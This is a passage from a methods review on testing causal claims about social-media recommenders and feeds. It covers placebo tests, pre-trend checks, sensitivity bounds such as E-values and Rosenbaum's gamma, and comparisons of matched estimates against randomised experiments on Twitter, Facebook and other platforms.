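| Start date | The day of assignment | The day of first engagement, or of a similar action by a comparison user |
| Follow-up | Two months for everyone, including people who stop posting | The same, with silence as a separate outcome |
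| Outcome | A questionnaire on mood | The language of people's posts |

Many of the errors a protocol reveals come from using information about the future. When an experiment assigns people to groups, nobody knows who will later stop posting, so the experimenters cannot leave those people out. Pal and colleagues left such people out of their news study, and also limited the comparison group to people who never engaged with the feed afterwards.

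Suppose 1,000 people with an average distress score of 0.50 start reading a news feed. It has no effect on 900 of them, but it raises the scores of the other 100 to 0.90 and drives them off the platform. The average increase across all 1,000 people is 0.04. A study that drops people who stop posting would find no effect on distress, while one that counts departures would find that the feed drove away a tenth of its readers.

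The protocol should also fix the analysis before anyone sees the outcomes. Researchers can publish a dated plan and build the matched groups from a file that ends at the start date. If they use old public data and already know roughly what the outcomes look like, they can develop the analysis on a random tenth of the users and run it once on the rest.

Even if a study copies the other rows perfectly, the problem in the third row remains. Users still chose their own group, and the protocol cannot show whether matching has accounted for their reasons.

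### Placebo tests

A placebo test repeats the analysis where the recommender cannot have had an effect, so any effect it finds must come from something else. Researchers can run one:

- on the matched groups' behaviour in earlier months that they did not use for matching
- at a false start date, as if the exposure had begun earlier than it did
- in a group that had no access to the recommender
- on an outcome that the recommender cannot affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome

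Reddit's News tab allows several such checks. No Android phone had the tab, so a researcher could compare owners of two Android brands before and after the launch. If their commenting on news changed by different amounts, that would show that phone choice alone can produce such gaps.

Moehring's test of political communities outside the tab is an example of the fourth kind. The estimates for all five were precise and close to zero.

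A placebo test is reassuring only if its confidence interval excludes effects as large as the main estimate. Chiou and Tucker's test of Facebook referrals at a false date found no significant effect, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include the fall they attributed to Facebook.

Pal and colleagues could run two such tests with the data they already have. They could treat each person's exposure as if it began 30 days earlier, match on the period before that, and compare the groups' mood scores in the 30 days before the real start date. If exposed users already scored much higher, the news could not have caused that difference. They could also repeat the study with another of the 11 feeds in the dataset. If depression scores rose just as much after people first liked a science post, the original result would probably reflect a burst of activity and not the news.

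A failed test does not show what caused the failure. For example, the implausible difference in word length in Pal and colleagues' study of language probably came from how the study handled people who had stopped posting, not from a confounder.

Passing a placebo test is limited evidence too, because the test detects only problems that also affect the placebo. The test with false start dates in the Spotify study, for instance, could not detect changes in people's lives that coincided with the real start dates.

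### Why tests of earlier trends often miss real differences

Studies that use difference-in-differences usually include an event-study plot, and readers check whether the pre-launch estimates are close to zero. Roth shows in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022) that this check is weaker than it looks.

Roth found 70 papers with such plots in three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018, and 12 of them had the data needed for a closer look. The most common formal standard was that no single earlier estimate should be statistically significant. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends the data could rule out.

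Roth then simulated studies like these 12 in which the two groups drifted steadily apart. In the worst case, a drift that the test would catch half the time produced a bias larger than the published effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time.

Suppose the gap in daily reading between two groups widens by 2 minutes a month, and a new feed has no effect. The researcher has data for the reference month, the month before it and the month after it, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 minute. The estimate averages −2 minutes for the earlier month and 2 minutes for the later one. Each is statistically significant about half the time, although the later one should be significant only 5 per cent of the time. After six months the false effect would reach 12 minutes.

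Keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. The earlier drift and the later rise are both measured from the same reference month, so if the gap in that month comes out too small by chance, the drift looks smaller and the rise looks larger. In the example, if chance variation is independent from month to month, the false effect averages about 2.4 minutes among studies that pass, compared with 2 among all studies. In Roth's simulations, the extra bias in the first period after exposure was as much as 103 per cent of the original bias.

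Roth points out that the 12 papers had already passed peer review, which may favour studies whose tests were too weak to find a problem. The simulations also assume that the groups drift apart at a steady rate. Tests do worse if the drift speeds up over time, and better if it slows down.

Researchers can calculate how large a drift their test would detect, and the Reddit study's published figures allow a rough version of this calculation. The News tab raised the monthly probability of commenting on news by 0.54 percentage points (p = 0.04), which implies a standard error of about 0.26. A drift of just under 0.06 points a month between iOS and Android users would produce the whole effect. If chance variation is independent from month to month, Moehring's joint test would detect a drift of this size only about one time in ten. Its p-value of 0.26 is therefore weak evidence for the overall result.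 The result for politics is better supported, because growing interest in politics among iPhone owners should also have appeared in the five placebo communities.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, worry that such criticism will lead researchers to stop testing earlier trends. They propose that researchers set the largest acceptable divergence in advance and report an estimate only if the earlier divergence falls below it. Researchers would then assume that the later divergence was no worse than the earlier one and widen the confidence interval to allow for it.

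They applied this to a 2009 pilot that abolished district councils in parts of Vietnam. For agricultural centres, the earlier trends differed so much that they reported no estimate. For cultural programmes and tap water, their intervals were wider than the usual ones and included zero. Someone still has to choose an acceptable level, but readers can see which level was chosen.

### Bounding the effect when trends may diverge

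Researchers can calculate how the estimate would change if trends were not exactly parallel, instead of asking whether they were. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) gives two ways to do this. Let δₜ be the gap that would have opened between the groups by month t without the exposure, measured from the reference month.

The relative-magnitudes bound limits each later change in the gap to a multiple of the largest earlier one:

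|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest change between neighbouring months before exposure)

Suppose the estimated effect is 2 minutes in the first month, and the gap never changed by more than 0.5 minutes from one month to the next before the launch. With M̄ = 1, the effect lies between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes. The divergence can grow by up to 0.5 minutes each month, so by the fourth month it could reach 2 minutes, and an estimate of 2 minutes would be consistent with no effect.

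Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when the numbers of periods before and after exposure are similar. Researchers can also report the M̄ at which the conclusion breaks down. Mendez (2026), in *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, works through an estimate that expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, raised coverage by 6.18 percentage points. That conclusion breaks down at an M̄ between 1.5 and 2.

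The same reasoning applies to Facebook's demotion of news. Talaga and colleagues estimated that reactions to news in April to October 2022 were 0.44 times what the trend in other posts predicted. Before the demotion, the largest shift between neighbouring periods was a factor of 1.43. If the later divergence was no larger than that (M̄ = 1), the true factor lies between 0.44/1.43 = 0.31 and 0.44 × 1.43 = 0.63, a fall of 37 to 69 per cent. To explain the whole fall, the divergence would have to be about 2.3 times the largest earlier one on a logarithmic scale.

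That calculation ignores sampling error, which is large here. The 95 per cent interval extends to 0.90, so a divergence of only 11 per cent would make it include 1, meaning no effect. Rambachan and Roth's software, HonestDiD, allows for both sampling error and possible divergence.

The smoothness bound suits groups that drift apart slowly. It limits how much the slope of the gap can change from one month to the next:

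|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M

With M = 0, the earlier drift continues in a straight line. If the gap had been widening by 0.5 minutes a month, researchers would subtract 0.5 from the first month's estimate of 2, leaving 1.5. With M = 0.2, the effect lies between 1.3 and 1.7 minutes.

Both bounds use past trends as a guide to later ones, and a longer record usually helps. According to a post on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, ten more earlier periods are reassuring partly because a difference in trends has had more time to emerge. Roth adds that a longer record is less reassuring when exposure depends on recent events. Someone who starts reading news because of a layoff may have had ordinary trends for years, and we could not infer the size of the bias from any multiple of those trends.

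### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers cannot use trends in this way when a matched study compares outcomes only after exposure. They can instead calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed one method for matched pairs. Let π be a person's probability of being exposed. After perfect matching, both members of a pair have the same π. Rosenbaum bounds allow their odds of exposure to differ by up to a factor Γ (gamma):

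1/Γ ≤ [πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] / [πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)] ≤ Γ

The probability that user i is the exposed member of the pair then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

Suppose a researcher has 100 matched pairs, and the exposed user has the higher distress score in 65 of them. If the feed has no effect and Γ = 1, the exposed user has a 50% chance of having the higher score in each pair. In the worst case for a larger Γ, the user with the higher score is the one more likely to be exposed in every pair.

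| Γ | Chance that the exposed user scores higher, at worst | Probability of 65 or more such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.18 |

The result remains significant at the 5 per cent level up to a Γ of about 1.3. It is fragile, because a hidden trait that raised the odds of exposure by a third could explain it. But this worst case assumes that the trait almost perfectly predicts which member of a pair has the higher score, and few real traits predict that so well.

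The E-value takes account of both links, from the confounder to exposure and from the confounder to the outcome. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced it for risk ratios, which compare how likely an outcome is in two groups. Let u be how many times more common the hidden trait is among exposed people, and v how many times more likely the outcome is among people with the trait. After adjustment for the recorded characteristics, the trait can inflate the risk ratio by at most

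B = uv / (u + v − 1)

In one study, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed ones to die of a respiratory infection, but the researchers had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and made such deaths four times as likely, it could have inflated the risk ratio by a factor of at most B = (2 × 4)/(2 + 4 − 1) = 1.6. The risk ratio after adjusting for smoking would still be at least 3.9/1.6 = 2.4.

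The E-value is the strength that both links would need, if they were equal, to explain the whole result. Setting u = v = E and B = RR gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and therefore

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 3.9, this is 7.2. For a risk ratio below 1, researchers use 1/RR instead.

#### The E-value for the Bluesky news study

Pal and colleagues' depression scores differed by 0.86 standard deviations. VanderWeele and Ding convert a standardised difference d into an approximate risk ratio:

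RR ≈ exp(0.91 × 0.86) = 2.19

E = 2.19 + √(2.19 × 1.19) = 3.8

To explain away the association, a hidden trait would have to be 3.8 times as common among exposed users and make a high depression score 3.8 times as likely. The sample is so large that the E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval also rounds to 3.8.

VanderWeele and Ding also allow researchers to use the ratio of the two averages when an outcome cannot be negative. For the depression scores that ratio is 1.51, which gives an E-value of only 2.4. Researchers should choose between these methods before they see the results.

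VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold associations are not common in the biomedical and social sciences. But before matching, exposed Bluesky users averaged 22 times as many quotes as comparison users (94.73 against 4.23), and quoting frequency is not among the characteristics that Pal and colleagues list for matching. These totals include activity after exposure, so the feed itself may have caused part of the gap.

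If a habit of quoting were still 22 times as common among exposed users after matching, it would explain the depression result only if it also made a high score about 2.3 times as likely. No matter how unequal the groups were, the habit would have to make a high score at least 2.19 times as likely, which is the risk ratio itself.

A lasting habit probably isn't that strong, because people who always write gloomily about public events would already have had high depression scores, and the researchers matched on those. A sudden change is more plausible, since a person who becomes absorbed in a political crisis could start quoting news and using darker language in the same week. Because the software's scores may partly reflect what people write about, such a change could easily double the chance of a high score.

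The quoting result shows how misleading a large E-value can be. Exposed users quoted 39.56 times as often after the start date, so the E-value is about 79. But the obvious confounder, earlier quoting, is nearly the same as the outcome. If earlier quoting were 22 times as common among exposed users and made later quoting 200 times as frequent, B would be about 20 and the ratio would fall to about 2.

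VanderWeele and Ding propose no cut-off for a good E-value. They suggest comparing it with E-values calculated for each recorded characteristic, as if the researchers had left that characteristic out. They also warn that the E-value does not cover measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting. It therefore does not address two of the main doubts about the news study, which concern the mood scores and the exclusion of people who stopped posting.

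### Varying the reasonable choices

A study also depends on decisions that other competent researchers would have made differently. They should repeat the analysis with each reasonable alternative and report all the estimates. For the news study, the main alternatives might be:

| Choice | Options | Likely reason if the estimate changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of exposure | Any engagement with a post from the feed, or a like of the feed itself | The effect comes from the authors, not the recommender |
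| Outcome window | First week, rest of the first month, or second month | A busy week, or a reaction that fades |
| Matching | Ten strata, or pairs within a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations | Exposed and comparison users in the same stratum still differ |
| Comparison group | People who never engage, people who engage later, or new users of another feed | The groups differ in activity or motives |

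These options give 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 estimates. Researchers can plot them from smallest to largest and mark which options produced each one. They should name the main analysis in the protocol so that nobody can pick the most striking estimate afterwards.

Estimates can differ across analysis choices because some choices change which effect the analysis measures. For example, the effect in the first week and the effect in the second month can both be correct and quite different. It is more worrying if the estimate depends on a choice that should not matter, such as the number of strata.

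The Reddit study found an increase in politics in both versions of the paper, but the increase in entertainment disappeared in the later version, so the politics result is more trustworthy.

The 36 similar estimates all come from the same records, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If people turn to the news when their lives get worse, all 36 estimates could be too high.

### Why large samples do not reduce bias

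An estimate has three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + chance error

Only the last part shrinks as the sample grows. In the news study, with roughly 82,500 people in each group, it is so small that any estimate above about 0.01 standard deviations is statistically significant.

All 21 outcomes in the study were significant at the 0.1 per cent level, including a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in how much people interacted with others (t = 7). Even with no real effect, a bias of 0.02 standard deviations would pass the same test, and the groups still differed by as much as 0.21 on one matched characteristic. The t-statistic of 174 for depression rules out chance, which was never a serious explanation, but it does not rule out bias.

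The same distinction affects sensitivity analysis. If the exposed user scored higher in 6,500 of 10,000 pairs instead of 65 of 100, the result would be 30 standard errors from the 50% expected by chance. Yet the Γ needed to explain the result would rise only from about 1.3 to 1.8, and if the share stayed at 65%, no sample size could raise it above 65/35 ≈ 1.86.

VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. Its association with a lower risk of childhood leukaemia has a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. Its association with a lower risk of ovarian cancer has a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. The evidence of an association is stronger for leukaemia, but a weaker confounder could explain that association away.

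With samples this large, it is better to judge an effect against the spread of results from placebo tests than by its p-value. The researchers could run the same analysis on the other feeds and on a range of false dates. If the placebo effects on depression scores were often as large as 0.5 standard deviations, an estimate of 0.86 would be much less convincing than it looks from its p-value. If they were all below 0.05 standard deviations, the estimate would be hard to dismiss as a product of the method.

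## How matched estimates compare with randomised results

A randomised experiment on the same exposure and population as a matched study can supply the right answer, whereas placebo tests and sensitivity analyses can only show that the matched estimate is doubtful. In a within-study comparison, researchers set aside the experiment's control group, estimate the effect again without randomisation, and measure the difference between the two results.

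### The job-training study

The method comes from research on employment programmes. In the mid-1970s, a US programme called National Supported Work gave disadvantaged workers a job for 9 to 18 months, choosing them at random from qualified applicants. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) used the experiment to estimate that the programme raised yearly earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment would have to. The table gives the results for men, with male household heads from one survey as the comparison group.

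| Method | Estimated effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| Experiment | +$886 |
| Raw difference | −$15,578 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 |
| Difference-in-differences | +$425 |
| Adjusted for all recorded characteristics, including earlier earnings | −$1,228 |

The difference-in-differences estimate came closest to the randomised result. But without the experiment, a researcher would have had good reason to distrust it, because the men's earnings had fallen shortly before they joined and would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

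LaLonde also compared the women with 118 survey respondents who had received welfare and were out of work. The two groups had earned almost the same before the programme, so the comparison passed the usual check on earlier outcomes, but it still overestimated the programme's effect by about $2,100. By 1979 the experiment's control group earned $3,819 a year on average and the survey respondents only $1,602. The control group had applied for a work programme, and applicants may be readier than others to take a job, a difference that past earnings would not show.

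Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with modern methods and found that most of them agree with one another once researchers drop people who have no counterparts in the other group. For a much-studied subset of the men, the estimates came close to the experimental result when the comparison group came from one survey. With the other survey, the estimates were all negative, although too imprecise to rule out the experimental result. Both comparison groups failed a placebo test, which checks for a false effect on earnings from before the programme. Imbens and Xu warn that the one success may have given researchers a "false sense of confidence". They consider matching most credible when researchers understand what drives people into the exposed group and have measured it.

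In studies like LaLonde's, a gap between the two estimates also need not come from selection, because survey respondents may live in other places or answer different questions about their earnings. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) discusses an alternative in which researchers randomly assign people either to an experiment or to a group that chooses its own treatment. The two such trials it examines had only 445 and 202 participants. In both, the unadjusted estimate from people who chose was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one, so the trials could not show whether adjustment removes bias. Platforms can avoid both the mismatched data and the small samples because they measure millions of users in the same way.

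### Four features on Twitter

Milli and colleagues ran four within-study comparisons on Twitter, each with millions of users. The benchmarks came from randomised tests that withheld a feature from a control group. Everyone else had the feature and could turn it off, but no more than a tenth did.

Suppose, as before, that offering a feature adds 9 minutes of use a day and 90 per cent of people keep it, so it adds 10 minutes a day for those who do. Suppose also that the people who turn it off are heavy users, who spend 67 minutes a day with or without it.

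| | Share of users | Minutes if nobody has the feature | Minutes if everyone is offered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it on | 90% | 37 | 47 |
| Turn it off | 10% | 67 | 67 |
| Everyone | 100% | 40 | 49 |

A researcher without the control group sees only the last column. People who keep the feature spend 20 minutes less than people who turn it off, so the feature appears to reduce use. A selection bias of 37 − 67 = −30 minutes hides the true effect of 10 minutes.

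Milli and colleagues put themselves in this researcher's position. They ignored the control group and compared people who kept each feature with people who turned it off, using four methods:

- the raw difference between the groups' averages
- exact matching on three yes-or-no characteristics: whether the account was private, had a profile picture, and accepted direct messages from anyone
- a regression, fitted to people who had turned the feature off, that predicted what the others would have done without it
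- weighting by propensity scores

The regression and the weighting used twelve characteristics: the three used for matching, the account's age, its numbers of tweets, followers and followed accounts, whether it was verified, whether Twitter had restricted it, whether its owner had marked its tweets as sensitive, and its settings for location and personalised advertising.

| Feature | Outcome | Experiment | Estimates without the control group |
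|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic timeline | Minutes on the timeline | Increase | Decrease |
| Personalised push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Personalised email notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Filter that hides low-quality notifications | Blocks of strangers who mention the user | Decrease | Decrease, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

All four methods failed for all four features. Weighting had brought the groups to within 0.1 standard deviations of each other, the usual limit, on almost every characteristic, so a researcher who relied on the balance check would have trusted estimates with the wrong sign.

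The benchmark for the timeline may also be flawed. People switch between timelines, so Milli and colleagues kept only those who had used a single type throughout. The control group could see only the chronological timeline, so this rule may have removed switchers from the other group alone, which would make the two groups slightly different. This flaw cannot explain the results for notifications, where the researchers made no such exclusion.

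### The argument about user choice

Milli and colleagues suggest two explanations for the wrong signs. People who change their settings may be "power users", who use Twitter a lot for reasons unrelated to the feature. Or they may be the minority of users who prefer an unpersonalised Twitter and spend more time there once they have it.

Milli and colleagues also make a broader argument, which they call a "Catch-22". Platforms offer settings partly because nobody has an adequate model of what each user wants, but a matched study of those settings has to account for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, which seems to require such a model. For example, someone who finds that personalisation makes Twitter worse will turn it off, enjoy Twitter more and stay longer, but the database does not record that preference. Milli and colleagues accept that this is not a formal contradiction,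 but they doubt that researchers can usually justify assuming they have accounted for everything relevant.

However, people's preferences for a feature do not always bias the estimated effect on those exposed to it. Suppose everyone would spend 40 minutes a day on a chronological timeline. The algorithmic timeline adds 10 minutes for most people and takes away 10 from the rest, who turn it off. Those who keep it spend 50 minutes and the others spend 40, so the raw difference gives the correct effect of 10 minutes. The estimate is biased only if the two groups would spend different amounts of time on Twitter without the algorithmic timeline. Researchers therefore need to predict how much people would use the platform without the feature, which is easier than explaining their preferences. Recent use is usually a good guide.

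The Twitter study had no measure of recent use. It counted tweets over the whole life of the account, so someone who posted thousands of tweets years ago and now rarely visits would look like a heavy user. Milli and colleagues explain that they could not measure activity in the week before the choice, because the features were on by default and people who never turned them off had no date of choice to count back from. They could have given those people placebo dates, as the Bluesky studies did for their comparison users, or measured everyone's activity before the experiment began. Either measure would be imperfect if the features were already running, because earlier activity would then partly reflect their effect.

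They also did not test difference-in-differences, which would remove the 30-minute gap in the example if it was the same before the feature existed.

The small number of people who opted out also made matching harder. If 5 per cent of people turn a feature off, each of them has to serve as the comparison for 19 people who kept it, on average. Studies of optional feeds usually have the opposite balance, with far more non-users than users.

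Finally, the argument applies to exposures that users choose. Milli and colleagues exempt designs that deal with confounding in another way, such as instrumental variables. Comparing users by which phone they use, as in the study of Reddit's News tab, also avoids most of the problem.

The study is strong evidence against comparing people by their settings after adjusting for a dozen account characteristics, but it is much less informative about matching on detailed records of what people did beforehand.

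### Friends' links on Facebook

Eckles and Bakshy tested such records in a study of how much more likely people are to share a link on Facebook if their News Feed shows them that a friend has shared it. People tend to have friends with similar interests, so someone whose friend shares a link might well have shared it anyway.

In the experiment, Facebook randomly chose a small percentage of user-link pairs and, for each pair, hid from the user any friend's post sharing the link. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130 per cent of the time, compared with 0.019 per cent for users from whom Facebook hid the post, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The experiment covered 220 million observations.

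Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the hidden cases with 677 million observations of people who had not been exposed to a friend sharing the link. They estimated propensity scores separately for each website, compared people within narrow strata of those scores, and repeated the analysis with different sets of characteristics.

| Characteristics used | Estimated ratio | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|
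| None | 28.5 | 0% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 28% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 39% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 91% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | 97% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | |

One characteristic accounted for most of the improvement: the number of links from the same website that the person had shared in the previous six months, which is close to an earlier measurement of the outcome. With more than 3,700 characteristics, the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from the experimental one. When prior sharing from the same website was left out, sharing from all the other websites only partly made up for it, and the estimate was 11.6.

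These percentages depend on the scale used to measure the effect. In the experiment, a friend's post raised the probability of sharing by 0.111 percentage points. The unadjusted comparison gave an estimate of 0.126 points and the fullest adjustment gave 0.113, so adjustment removed 88 per cent of the bias on this scale.

The improvement also came mostly from popular websites. For the fifth of websites least popular before the study, the estimates were similarly biased whatever the adjustment. Few people had shared anything from those sites, so researchers could not tell from past sharing who was interested in them. Studies of new feeds have the same problem, because people have no record of behaviour on a subject they have only just discovered.

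The Facebook and Twitter studies also differed in how people came to be exposed. On Facebook, whether people saw a particular link depended on what their friends posted and how Facebook ranked it, rather than on their own decision. The main confounder was the interests that friends shared, which past sharing measures well. In contrast, Twitter users who turned off a feature were reacting to the feature itself.

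### Advertising on Facebook

Detailed records did not help nearly as much with advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 randomised comparisons between people who could be shown a Facebook advertising campaign and people who could not. The median campaign ran for 30 days and involved about 7.4 million people. As in the Twitter study, the researchers set aside the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who did not.

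The data included more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, such as recent activity, interests, earlier purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's estimate of how likely the person was to respond. The methods were stratified propensity-score matching with 100 strata and double machine learning, a doubly robust method that uses machine learning to predict both who will be exposed and who will buy. The table gives the median lift. Lift is the increase in the share of people who took a step, as a percentage of the share who would have taken it without the advertisement.

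| Step | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

In 80 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the step, matching gave an estimate closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison did. But it removed at least half of the error in only about 40 per cent of cases.

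Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the methods. Facebook auctions each advertising space, and the result depends on the advertisers' bids, the quality of each advertisement, and Facebook's continually updated prediction of how likely the person is to respond. The researchers had each person's activity and interests as recorded on the Sunday before the campaign, and the prediction from the first auction that considered that person. Someone who began shopping for a sofa two weeks later would become more likely both to see a furniture advertisement and to buy a sofa, but these records would not show the change. To reproduce the selection, Facebook would have to keep the inputs to every auction, which Gordon and colleagues think would be too complex and expensive to justify.

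Recommender systems raise the same difficulty because a feed that reranks posts every time someone opens it may respond to what that person did a minute ago, while an outside researcher's records may stop a month earlier. Matching on the platform's own inputs, as in the study of Chinese construction suppliers, works only if the records show those inputs as they were when the platform made its decision.

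Both methods came closer to the randomised results when campaigns sought new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser, when few people would have bought without the advertisement, and when a smaller share of the test group had seen it. A smaller share left more unexposed people to compare with, which supports the suspicion that Twitter's tiny opt-out groups made matching harder. Even in the better cases, the average error remained large.

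#### Small effects need better matching

The difference between the two Facebook studies also reflects the size of the effects they were trying to measure. Suppose matching underestimates what exposed people would have done without exposure by a proportion k. The estimated ratio of outcomes with and without exposure is then

true ratio / (1 − k)

In the study of links, k was about 9 per cent even with the fullest adjustment. This error hardly matters when the true ratio is 6.8, because the estimate is then 7.4. But the same error would make a 5 per cent lift from an advertisement look like a lift of about 15 per cent, three times the true effect.

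Many effects of recommenders are closer in size to those of advertisements than to a friend's influence on sharing. Reddit's News tab raised the monthly probability of commenting on news by 3.3 per cent. A matched comparison that underestimated the outcome without exposure by 9 per cent would have given an estimated rise of about 13 per cent. Matching that is good enough to study a friend's influence may therefore be useless for measuring the effect of a modest change to a feed. Small errors matter less when the estimate is large, but the reversed signs on Twitter show that selection can produce large errors too.

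### Following or ignoring recommendations on MovieLens

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014), an early and influential paper, used long-term records from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to study whether recommendations narrow what people watch. It measured how varied films were by the tags users had given them. It compared users who chose to follow the site's recommendations with users who ignored them, at the beginning and end of their rating histories.

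The site recommended a slightly narrower range of films to people over time, but the narrowing was smaller among users who watched the recommended films. These users also gave higher ratings. *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, the researchers' account on the GroupLens website, presents this as a surprise, since the usual worry is that recommenders trap people in ever more similar content.

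The title suggests that taking recommendations caused the difference, but the design can't establish that. Like difference-in-differences, it assumes that both groups' tastes would have developed in the same way without the recommendations. People who accept suggestions may be more curious to begin with and might have kept exploring anyway. People who ignore suggestions may do so because they have settled on a favourite genre, which would also explain why their choices narrowed. The higher ratings could arise because people are more likely to follow a recommender whose suggestions match their taste.

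Both groups also used MovieLens, so neither shows what people would watch without a recommender. The study compares two responses to the same system.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar offer an explanation for the finding in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. In their simulation of users choosing films, each user's choices became more similar over time even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made different users' choices more alike. The simulation shows that following recommendations could produce the pattern on MovieLens, but not that it did, since differences between the kinds of people who follow and ignore recommendations could also produce it.

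The later MovieLens experiment cannot answer the question either, because it randomised films rather than users. A benchmark for this study would need to randomly give some users recommendations and others none, then track how varied their viewing was over months or years.

### Recent tests on feeds and recommenders

No within-study comparison of matched feed users seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest studies check other kinds of estimates or compare recommended items with random ones.

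*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates the effect of Netflix's recommendations with a model that relies on chance variation in what the service shows people. The researchers tested the model in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, and fewer from the others. This is a stronger check than most observational studies get, but it tests whether the model can estimate effects from small variations in recommendations, not whether matching can correct for people's choice to use a recommender.

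*When Category Means Move* (2026) uses KuaiRand, a public dataset in which a video service replaced some recommended videos with randomly chosen ones. The main analysis compares 219,707 records of ordinary recommendations with 893,793 records of random insertions. Outsiders could use such data to check estimates of how people respond to particular videos. The dataset does not record a video's position in the list or which video the random one replaced, which limits what they can adjust for. The service did not withhold its recommender from anyone, so the data contain no benchmark for the effect of having one.

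Even platforms still publish comparisons based on users' own choices. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes a feature on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, that lets people ask for changes to their feed in ordinary language. The study compares the week before a user's request with the week after. It reports separate results for people who posted a request publicly, reposted someone else's or made one privately, and acknowledges that this does not remove self-selection within each group. People probably ask for a change when their interests have just shifted, so the following week would look different even if the feature did nothing.

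The studies by Pal and colleagues match users on hundreds of measures of earlier behaviour, so their method is closer to that of the Facebook study of links than to that of the Twitter study. But no experiment shows how much bias remains. The operator of a custom feed on Bluesky could run a good test by giving a random half of its new users a chronological version of the feed for a few months. Researchers could then estimate the same effect by matching the other half with people who had never opened the feed but saw the same accounts in chronological order, and compare this estimate with the experimental result.

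The 2023 field experiment on X recorded which feed people had used before it assigned them one, which provides some of the data needed to compare matched and randomised estimates. Researchers could match people who had chosen the algorithmic feed with people who had chosen the chronological one, and compare the difference in their political views with the randomised result. The two estimates would measure slightly different effects, because people may have used the feed they chose for years, while the experiment lasted about seven weeks.

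## Spillovers, feedback and lasting effects

The experiments in the previous section and the matched estimates they were used to check both assume that one user's exposure does not change another user's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Recommender systems often cause it because they divide limited attention among competing items and learn from all users at once.

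Let Y(1; s) and Y(0; s) be the average outcomes with and without exposure when a share s of all users is exposed. A perfectly matched study estimates

Y(1; s) − Y(0; s)

A regulator deciding whether to allow a feed needs the effect of giving it to everyone instead of nobody:

Y(1; 100%) − Y(0; 0%)

Without interference, the matched estimate equals the effect on exposed users. With interference, it equals that effect minus the spillover onto the comparison group. Spillovers that raise the comparison group's outcome make the estimate too low, and spillovers that reduce it make the estimate too high.

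### Limited places

Suppose 100 creators each get 100 views a day, and readers have time for only 10,000 views a day in total. A recommender begins to promote 50 of the creators, who each gain 20 views a day, while each of the others loses 20. The promoted creators now get 120 views and the others 80, so a matched comparison estimates an effect of 40 views, twice what the promoted creators gained. Promoting all 100 would have gained them nothing. Facebook's non-news pages may have been a contaminated comparison group for the same reason, if views moved between them and the news pages.

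Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2025), in *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms*, built a simulation from about 400,000 hotel searches on Expedia. In the simulation, raising prices at every hotel cut the booking rate by 0.050. When they raised prices at only some hotels and compared those with the rest, the estimated drop was 0.091, about 80% too large, because customers who avoided the more expensive hotels booked the others.

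Users can also compete with one another when stock is limited. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2022) gives an example with two users and three hotels that have one room each. One algorithm lists the hotels as A, B, C and another as C, B, A. Users book the first hotel on their list with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4 and the third with 1/8, if it still has a room. If both users see the same list and arrive in random order, they book 0.71 rooms each on average. If they see different lists, they book 0.78 each, because they are less likely to want the same room. A test that gives each algorithm to half the users therefore overstates bookings by 10 per cent.

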